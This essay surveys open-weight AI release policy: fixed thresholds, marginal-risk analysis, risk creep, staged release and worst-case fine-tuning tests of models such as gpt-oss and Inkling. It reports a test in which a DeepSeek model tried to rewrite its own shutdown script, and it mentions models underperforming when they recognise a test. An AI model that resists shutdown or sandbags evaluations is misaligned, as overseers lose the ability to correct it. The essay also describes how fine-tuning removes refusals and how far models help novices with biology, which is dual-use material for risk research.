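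Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, which all publish some open models, were among the twelve. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published neither a framework nor anything METR counted as a partial substitute: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Five of the six publish open weights.

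| Developer | Signed in Seoul or later? | Published thresholds? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes, since February 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | No | METR, December 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
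| DeepSeek | No | Yes, since December 2026 | DeepSeek's own policy |

Z.ai is the most worrying case in the table because its models are so good at hacking. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the company published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the next model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious problem, but Z.ai had not said what result would have made it withhold the weights.

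In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the ones from Seoul (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that set conditions for release. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will place each model in one of three tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model is in the lowest tier in an area if it trails the best open model there, and in the highest if it rivals the best closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a highest-tier model only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines.

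The term "red line" comes from Chinese work on AI safety. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warnings that a model is approaching one. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a later version of the framework that report draws on.

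Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters on its hosted service. In a recent outside test, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% of the time with them.

DeepSeek's red lines don't move when a rival releases a model, but the company analyses its own model against them only if that model is at least as capable as the strongest open one. If another company published a model that had crossed a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under its standard procedure. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. Other developers now know that DeepSeek would withhold a model at some point, but they would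 have trouble predicting which one.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

A threshold for biological weapons rests on the assumption that publishing a model above it would do more harm than good. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who works on the risk of losing control of AI, examined that assumption in 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt asked what would happen if models that really had this ability became available as open weights.

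Greenblatt estimated an average of about 100,000 deaths a year across possible outcomes. In most years the releases might kill nobody, and most of the total comes from a small chance of a pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought such releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar disaster by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about a third of a point, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID.

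The estimate compares a world with these open models to one where only closed models have the ability and their safeguards work well. It depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence want to commit bioterrorism, which Greenblatt says is very uncertain. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would lower the figure. Widely publicized early attacks could raise it by inspiring imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States.

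Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Publishing the weights instead of only hosting the model would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output to offset that damage, and he doubts it would. If nothing else mattered, he would consider the releases harmful on balance.

But he thinks the effect of open weights on larger AI risks matters more. He puts the chance that AI systems take over at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people, counting takeover and other causes. Open weights might lower these risks, because they let researchers outside the companies retrain the models and study their internals, and let the public see what AI can do. If the releases reduced the expected death toll by one part in 16,000, they would save as many lives as they take in a year.

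Because such a small reduction would be enough, the argument depends less on the exact chance of a takeover than on whether publishing large models reduces it at all. One commenter doubted that it does, because safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with small ones, which would become dangerous later. The reply was that larger models would become more useful as the tools for studying them improved. Greenblatt also accepts that open weights could do harm by speeding up AI development, and that their benefits would shrink greatly if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

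He doesn't recommend publishing such models. He calls it paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks a company that did it without approval from an impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. But he also thinks that people mainly worried about a takeover shouldn't campaign against these releases, because in his view the benefits probably outweigh the deaths and the fight would lose them political support. He would rather they press companies to keep their promises, test honestly and remove virology from the training data.

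Greenblatt also has a threshold, but it is higher than the ability to help amateurs make weapons. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the same is probably true once models can significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

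### False alarms and missed ones

People who distrust thresholds, such as Nathan Lambert, often cite the false alarm over GPT-2. If a developer repeatedly withholds harmless models, nobody will listen to its warning about a dangerous one.

Still, OpenAI could easily reverse its decision to withhold GPT-2. It published the full model later in 2019, so people lost only some months of access, whereas a developer that publishes a dangerous model by mistake can't recall it. The alarm over GPT-2 also concerned what people might do with fluent text, which OpenAI could only guess at. A developer today can measure whether a model helps people with laboratory work. The GPT-2 case is a good reason to demand such evidence before withholding a model, but we can infer little from it about what the evidence will show.

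A developer can also make the opposite mistake and discover only after release that its model had crossed the threshold. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated a perhaps 35% chance that OpenAI's o3 could already give substantial help with weapons if someone drew out its full abilities. The model outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology, and OpenAI had deployed it without special safeguards against this kind of misuse. Because OpenAI hosted o3, it could still have added them. A model might even do badly on purpose if it recognised that it was being tested, and Meta included separate tests for this danger in version 2.

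Developers can reduce this risk by releasing only models that fall some distance below the threshold, as DeepSeek's safety margin is meant to ensure. They can also train a model to be as dangerous as possible before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Neither precaution helps much if users later elicit stronger capabilities from the model than its developer could.

### Waiting for the first small disaster

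Scott Alexander, who argues for waiting in Astral Codex Ten, would accept some of these mistakes. He thinks people should push for action in advance only when waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. A takeover meets that test because a hostile AI would try to hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't think criminal hacking meets it, because he expects governments to step in.

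Bioterrorism is harder to classify. Alexander points out that the classic agents, anthrax, ricin and botulinum, are poorly suited to killing on a huge scale. But he expects that a government would panic and ban open weights even if an AI-assisted anthrax mailing killed only two people instead of one.

He raises the counterargument that a huge attack may come without a small one before it. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which makes an early warning more likely. If it doesn't, he thinks hacking alone will get people's attention.

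An early attack would work as a warning only if investigators learned that AI had helped, and someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. Greenblatt's worry about imitators also applies, because the publicity that frightened a government into acting could give other people the idea. Hacking is a more dependable source of alarm, but a government frightened by hacking might restrict models that can break into computers but not ones that are good at virology.

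Alexander is advising people who might campaign for a ban. He thinks they would lose and use up goodwill they need for problems that can't wait. A developer that withholds its own model uses up none of that goodwill, so it can accept his advice about campaigning and still keep a fixed threshold.

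## Marginal risk: judging a release by what it adds

A developer that goes by marginal risk starts with what other companies have published, which a developer with a fixed threshold ignores. If anyone can already download five models that write convincing scam emails, a sixth probably won't cost many more people their savings, so the developer may decide to publish it.

Marginal risk is a difference:

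*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

A release's marginal risk is the expected harm if the weights are published minus the expected harm if they aren't. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 5,000 people counts as five deaths. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a release, because the developer either publishes the weights or doesn't. At least one of the two estimates is therefore a guess about what criminals would have done otherwise, and people who disagree about a release often disagree about that guess.

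### Six steps, with phishing as the example

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating the difference, adapted from how computer-security specialists analyse threats. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money, shows how the steps work.

The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For example, a small gang might use an open model to write messages to a company's accounts staff that mention each person's real projects and colleagues. An intelligence service has more money and other methods, so the analyst would need to assess it separately.

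The second and third steps describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. For phishing, the existing risk is the money companies already lose to emails that people write by hand. The existing defences include spam filters, warnings built into operating systems, and laws against fraud.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm that gets past those defences. Kapoor and colleagues use phishing as an example of a risk that existing defences handle well, since filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it. Showing that a model writes excellent phishing emails is therefore weak evidence. A rise in the number that reach and fool people would be better evidence.

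The fifth step is to ask how easily people could defend against any new risk that remains. Mail providers can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of the same models. Finally, the analyst writes down the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here might be that filters will still work when the gang sends a thousand different emails instead of a thousand copies of one.

The six steps estimate only the risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a developer also has to weigh the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it, and that no such analysis covers dangers nobody has thought of.

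### The evidence in 2024 and since

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies against their framework, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. Hazell's 2023 phishing study described the threat but didn't cover existing defences or give evidence of added risk. The biology study showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase it.

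Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because adapted open models made such images much easier to produce than Photoshop had. Many of these models ran on an iPhone, so stopping their spread was hopeless. They recommended acting against the adapted models and the sites that share the images.

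The judgement about security flaws is now out of date. It depended on three assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By autumn 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on its own. The defenders Anthropic chose for early access to Claude Mythos Preview had comparable tools months earlier, but many volunteers who maintain open-source software did not. The first assumption therefore holds for only some defenders, and a new analysis would have to treat the two groups separately.

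In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and models. They work at Concordia AI and at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows why marginal risk is hard to measure. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) believed that publishing the model added little risk, but called their estimate noisy. The model's rank against other models and human experts changed from test to test, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack. The researchers also couldn't prepare every rival model as thoroughly as their own, and test scores leave out qualities that matter to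 a criminal, such as how easy a model is to adapt and how often it hallucinates.

### The answer depends on the baseline

Suppose a country would lose $103 million a year to phishing after a new model's release, and the model is good enough that criminals who have it don't need any other. The harm the release adds depends on what the analyst assumes criminals would have without it.

| Baseline: what criminals have without the new model | Yearly loss without it | Added by the release |
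|---|---|---|
| Web search and other older tools | $80 million | $23 million |
| Older tools and hosted closed models | $95 million | $8 million |
| Older tools, closed models and the open models already published | $100 million | $3 million |

A campaigner could truthfully say that the model makes phishing 29% worse, and the developer could truthfully reply that the figure is 3%. The last row comes closest to what the release itself would change. The first row is better for judging how dangerous such models have become overall.

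A developer might also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model as a hosted service. The added risk depends on how good the service's defences are. If users can easily bypass the hosted model's refusals, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

The US government had to choose a baseline in 2024, when its telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported on open models under an executive order from President Biden. NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting the open models then available. The agency defined marginal risk narrowly, counting a risk only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from small models or older technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already public. Because a risk had to meet all three conditions, only the smallest of the three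 differences would count, which in the phishing example is $3 million.

A developer could use such a definition to excuse releasing almost any model if somebody else had already released a similar one. NTIA anticipated this and added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

NTIA recommended monitoring after finding too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, or to conclude that they would never be justified. It wanted the government to list specific risks and choose an early warning sign, a threshold for action, and possible responses for each one. The responses could include forbidding the release of certain weights. NTIA admitted that the government didn't yet have the capacity to do much of this.

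NTIA also warned that because researchers mostly study models that are already public, the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. To get earlier warning, the agency proposed monitoring closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open ones later. It called this lag the "policymaking runway". The UK AI Security Institute has since measured the lag for hacking at 4 to 7 months, which leaves little time to pass a law.

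### How small additions become a large risk

Suppose every developer agrees to publish a model only if it adds no more than 5% to the risk that exists on the day of release, and each new model adds 4%. Every release follows the rule, but each 4% is added to a total that already includes the risk from earlier releases. After 20 releases, the risk is about 2.19 times its starting level (1.04^20).

The calculation assumes that each model is a little more dangerous than the last and that defences stay the same. A twentieth model that only equals the nineteenth adds almost nothing, and the total risk could fall if people repaired their software quickly enough. But measurement errors could make the total much higher. OpenAI found its estimate so noisy that a developer might easily mistake an 8% increase for a 4% one, and 20 increases of 8% would multiply the risk by about 4.7.

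This growth through many small steps is risk creep. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents it as the main drawback of a moving baseline. The Forum is an industry body whose six members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper also warns that one irresponsible developer could publish a risky model and so shift the baseline for everyone else, which makes marginal tests an awkward basis for an agreement.

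The alternative is a static baseline, fixed at a date such as 2023, which shows how small increases in risk add up. But the Forum points out that a company that kept to such a baseline could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Forum left the choice open, and in June 2025 its members were handling it differently.

| Company | How it allowed for other tools and rivals' models in June 2025 |
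|---|---|
| Anthropic | Assessed dangers, before safeguards, against what was possible in 2023; could reconsider its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similar system without comparable protection, but only if this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm |
| Google | Might let its own measures depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones |
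| Microsoft | Counted uplift beyond currently available tools, including open models |
| Meta | Counted only outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' models, could not achieve |
| Amazon | Counted uplift beyond existing tools and public research |

Only Anthropic had fixed a date, and its exception for rivals meant that even its safeguards could change. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to remain more cautious than the rival that had prompted a change. A company that keeps this promise won't be the least cautious, but if every rival becomes a little less cautious, it can too.

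Measuring added risk from a fixed date would stop risk creep if developers kept to that baseline. If the 5% limit applied to all the risk added since then, the first release in the example would pass at 4% and the second would fail at about 8%. A cumulative limit of 50% would allow ten releases, which together would add 48%, and stop the eleventh.

The eleventh developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more than the first one did. It would also give up customers for little benefit if a twelfth developer ignored the limit. Someone would have to keep a running total across all the companies and measure every release in the same way. Neither the Forum nor Tse and colleagues name anyone who does this.

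Tse and colleagues propose a milder remedy, in which each developer periodically reviews whether the accumulated growth in capabilities should change its threshold for release. This is easier to adopt because it needs no central body to keep count, but without a fixed limit, a review can end in a decision to keep releasing models. Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases that each add little risk can't add up to a dangerous level. It may be most practical to set a fixed threshold as a ceiling and use the marginal test only below it. A developer could then publish a twentieth model that helps with phishing, but would still withhold one that helped amateurs spread a disease, even if many rivals had already published such a model.

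### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company, published its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company explained its decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an unusually clear example of a marginal-risk test in use. Because neither model was among the most capable in the world, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

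The company's own staff ran three groups of tests. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broader range of harmful requests, including requests to act through software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three groups, the company found both models in line with other open models.

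Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable people, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. According to the company, none found that Inkling's abilities would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker.

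Finally, Thinking Machines ran a worst-case study. It trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on hacking and weapons. The retrained versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

The published scores make this conclusion plausible. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scores 63.8% on a test of command-line work, compared with 82.7% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. On difficult academic questions, Inkling scores 29.7% and GLM-5.2 scores 40.1%. A criminal looking for the most capable open model in July would have had little reason to choose Inkling.

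But these tests measure general ability, and the company gave no scores for the tests on weapons. It also did not define how much added risk would be material. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company's summary of its own results and of the four testers' findings.

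Thinking Machines said that finding a model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals can still make harm easier, for instance because it is cheaper to run. So the company also considered how accessible and customizable its models were, and whether their ability to handle images and audio mattered.

Inkling-Small shows why accessibility needs its own check. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), this compressed version of Inkling can run on one Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling needs at least four, and it scores 40 on a general index of ability, compared with Inkling's 41. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, another open model of about the same size as Inkling-Small, also scored 40. If Inkling-Small had instead been the first open model with that much ability at that size, it could have put the ability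 within reach of many more people.

Audio is a less clear case because Inkling appeared to add something new there. On one test of audio understanding, it scored 56.6%, while the open model MiMo V2.5 scored 30.4%. Understanding speech well isn't dangerous in itself, and the company did test the models with harmful audio prompts, but readers could have judged the risk better if it had published those results.

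Thinking Machines also admitted that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or worded indirectly. It described this as normal for an open model and advised businesses to add their own filters. The advice is useful to an honest business. But calling a weakness normal is the same reasoning that produces risk creep, since each developer can point to the weaknesses of earlier models.

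The baseline also soon rose, when Z.ai launched the much more capable GLM-5.3 in August. By September, a far more dangerous Inkling would have passed the same comparison with open models. Thinking Machines recognised that its approach would have to change as its models got closer to the frontier.

### Staged release

The company plans to widen access to more capable models in steps. At each step, it would choose the most open option the evidence supports. A small group of defenders might first use the model through a hosted service to find and repair weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. Vetted defenders could then train the model further on the company's machines to build their own protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights.

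Staged release is meant to lower marginal risk by reducing the harm that releasing the model would cause. Publishing a model does less damage if defenders have already repaired the flaws it can find. The company also learns from each stage and can stop while the weights are still on its own machines.

The stage at which users train a hosted model is the most interesting because it offers much of the freedom of open weights. Users can adapt the model with their own data and methods, while the company can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access. It also sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this stage, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

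Monitored access provides limited evidence because it shows how people misuse a model while the company is watching, and a patient criminal can wait for the weights. The larger benefit is probably the defenders' head start, which depends on how long each stage lasts. The company acknowledges a dilemma here, since defenders learn by using capable models, but each time it widens access to help them, it also lets in more people who might misuse the model.

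Thinking Machines says the steps don't lead automatically to publication. In July it had not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or make it stop, and it promised a fuller framework that would include stop conditions. Until it publishes those conditions, outsiders can't tell which model would lead it to stop.

Thinking Machines began releasing in stages with its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) offered the model only through Tinker and announced that the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week gives defenders little time. It is also odd to name the publication week before getting the test results, although the company could still have changed its mind.

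Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model scored 31 on the testing firm's index of general ability, an 18-point gain over Inkling-Small in just over three months. It would be the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its weights were released. The index doesn't measure danger, but an assessment from July would be of little use for a model that had improved so much. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to a model's data, training, design, tools or form of release.

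Z.ai followed a similar sequence with GLM-5.3, opening its hosted service to more people after the security partners evaluated the model and before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of release for models in a middle "yellow zone", where the risks are tolerable only with extra measures. They recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses one of their red lines. Their guidance for developers is a rare case of staff from a leading open developer endorsing a stopping point in writing.

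### Publishing only what is behind the frontier

Many developers use a simpler rule and publish only models less capable than the best closed ones. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before the more capable GPT-5. The rule is a rough test of marginal risk because people have already seen a closed model do whatever the open one can do, and defenders have had some time to respond.

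Comparing an open-weights model with existing closed models gives a rough measure of marginal risk, because the closed models may have safeguards that work. If most criminals can't get past a closed model's filters, publishing the weights of an equally capable model gives them something new, even if the closed model is a year old. The months between the two releases help only if somebody uses them to prepare.

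Tse and colleagues recommend a graded version. A model that surpasses the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the frontier would get standard tests, and one well below it would get simpler tests, with more left to the industry to govern itself. This saves effort on harmless models. But a model that can break into company networks is still dangerous even if closed models can do it faster, so the graded version is safe only when combined with their red lines, which don't depend on the frontier.

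Ben Brooks objects to the rule for a different reason. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, he argues that it would make everyone who needs the most capable AI depend on a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". Businesses would have to rent systems they couldn't inspect or adapt. Brooks thinks developers and governments are accepting this dependence because of speculative risks. He wants open models permitted by default, and restricted only when confident evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Some of those measures don't involve the model, such as having banks block suspicious payments and having companies check who is ordering synthetic DNA.

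Brooks's support for open weights is conditional. He accepts limits on technology designed for crime or useful only for crime, which would cover very few general-purpose models. If necessary, he would also require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before a release, share the findings with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document their reasons for releasing. He grants that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw it if someone later discovers a danger.

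Part of his case is now out of date. In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software. The evidence of risk from hacking is now much stronger, though this doesn't refute his standard for evidence.

The best reply to Brooks draws on NTIA's idea of a runway, published a year before his essay. Brooks wants confident evidence before anyone restricts a model, and the gap between closed and open models gives people time to gather it. When a closed model is the first to have a new ability, researchers can study it and the company can still withdraw the model. If an open model has the ability first, the evidence and the harm may come at the same time. The kind of pre-release testing Brooks accepts would reduce this problem, but testers miss things, and nobody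 can correct the mistake once the weights are open.

The delay also does less harm than Brooks's talk of feudalism suggests. A business that waits six months for an open model still gets one that it can inspect, adapt and keep. Brooks could answer that a business always six months behind will lose to competitors who can afford the best closed model, and that this disadvantage grows as AI does more of the work. His point is strong against a rule that keeps every frontier model closed, including one whose only advance is in translation or mathematics.

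The rule is also too permissive about dangerous models. A few months may be enough to repair important software but are not enough to prepare a country for a new disease. If a closed company built a model that helps amateurs make pathogens, a developer whose only rule was to stay six months behind would publish a similar one half a year later.

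## Testing an open model at its most dangerous, and training it to stay below a threshold

To avoid publishing such a model, a developer first has to find out how much it could help someone make a pathogen. Testing only the version it plans to publish isn't enough, because anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

Developers of open models have usually reported how often their models refuse harmful requests. This number is useful for a hosted service, since most customers can only type questions and read the answers. For open weights, it mainly measures how the model responds to people who don't modify it. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper tells his audience to search Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", which turns up about 7,000 models that people have deliberately trained to drop their safeguards and that anyone can use.

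Refusals can also hide what a model can do. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, which a refusal test would have counted as a success. A copy that OpenAI trained to answer scored higher than the human experts.

Worst-case testing avoids this mistake by training a copy of the model to be as dangerous as the developer can make it, then testing that copy. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines later tested retrained versions of Inkling this way, though Inkling was well behind the frontier. Casper and colleagues also warn that as long as most evaluations ignore tampering, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that make the results look good.

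### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

OpenAI's policy for severe risks covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* deals with biology and hacking but leaves out self-improvement, because the researchers thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that a little extra training wouldn't change that.

They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To play this attacker, they first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version to be good at biology and another at hacking, giving each suitable practice material and tools.

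OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, the researchers also tested three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Worst-case gpt-oss against open models |
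|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on the stages of making a threat | Worse | Too close to all three to separate |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
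| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues say the worst-case model stayed below o3 on average. That is a fair summary of OpenAI's own tests, but in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models performed about equally. The training greatly improved the model's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at the subject. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

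The hacking version hardly improved on the original gpt-oss. The original never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it usually failed because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily or abandoned promising ideas too soon.

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The worst-case model was no better than o3, and o3 was below High, so gpt-oss should be below High too. A developer with a fixed threshold needs this argument. The comparison with open models also supports release on marginal-risk grounds, because on most of the biology tests some published model already scored about as well as the release version of gpt-oss. The scores probably understate the other models' capabilities, because the researchers hadn't retrained them.

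The argument about the threshold depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, and Ryan Greenblatt was unsure that it had. If o3 could already give substantial help with weapons, a model about as capable was not clearly safe to publish. o3 was also close to the High threshold. OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss.

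### What a worst-case test can miss

A developer that succeeds in making its model dangerous has shown that it can be done, but one that fails may not have tried the right method. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore treat the result of any such attack as a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge what they might have missed. They trained on fairly little material, and the hacking portion included no real, previously unknown security flaws. Their models used basic tools (a browser or a command line), although other researchers had got better results with software that keeps track of a long job and divides it among several copies of a model. An attacker could also try to restore the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

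Repeated attempts can also get more out of a model. The researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software at home can fail that many times, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a bank's network probably can't.

The bigger difficulty is that people can keep making the model more capable after the test. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI measured how capable its own staff could make gpt-oss. Since then people have built better software for running models as agents, and newer models can write training material for older ones. OpenAI could repeat the test, but a worse result would come too late to keep the weights private.

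This hardly matters any more for gpt-oss, because an attacker in late 2026 would download GLM-5.3 instead of trying to improve a much weaker model. But the developer of a model that is the best of its kind at release needs a safety margin below its threshold, and there is no established way to decide how wide that margin should be. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested further training, although people can also merge models, compress them or cut parts out, and no one has settled which of these a developer should try.

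Some developers release models without a safety evaluation of their own. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2.5 in 2026, which left the job to independent researchers. Such outside evaluations help people decide how to defend themselves, and they may shame a developer into testing its next model, but they can't stop a release because the weights are already out. Governments have started to do some of this work. CAISI and its British counterpart tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, but they concentrated on hacking.

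### From test scores to laboratory work

Most of OpenAI's biology tests consist of on-screen questions, but an attacker has to keep cells alive, measure tiny volumes of liquid and notice when something has gone wrong. Two studies published in February 2026 show how much this difference can matter. In both, novices had access to models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

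*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems entirely on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

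For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous content switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

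The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to mean anything, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement on screen.

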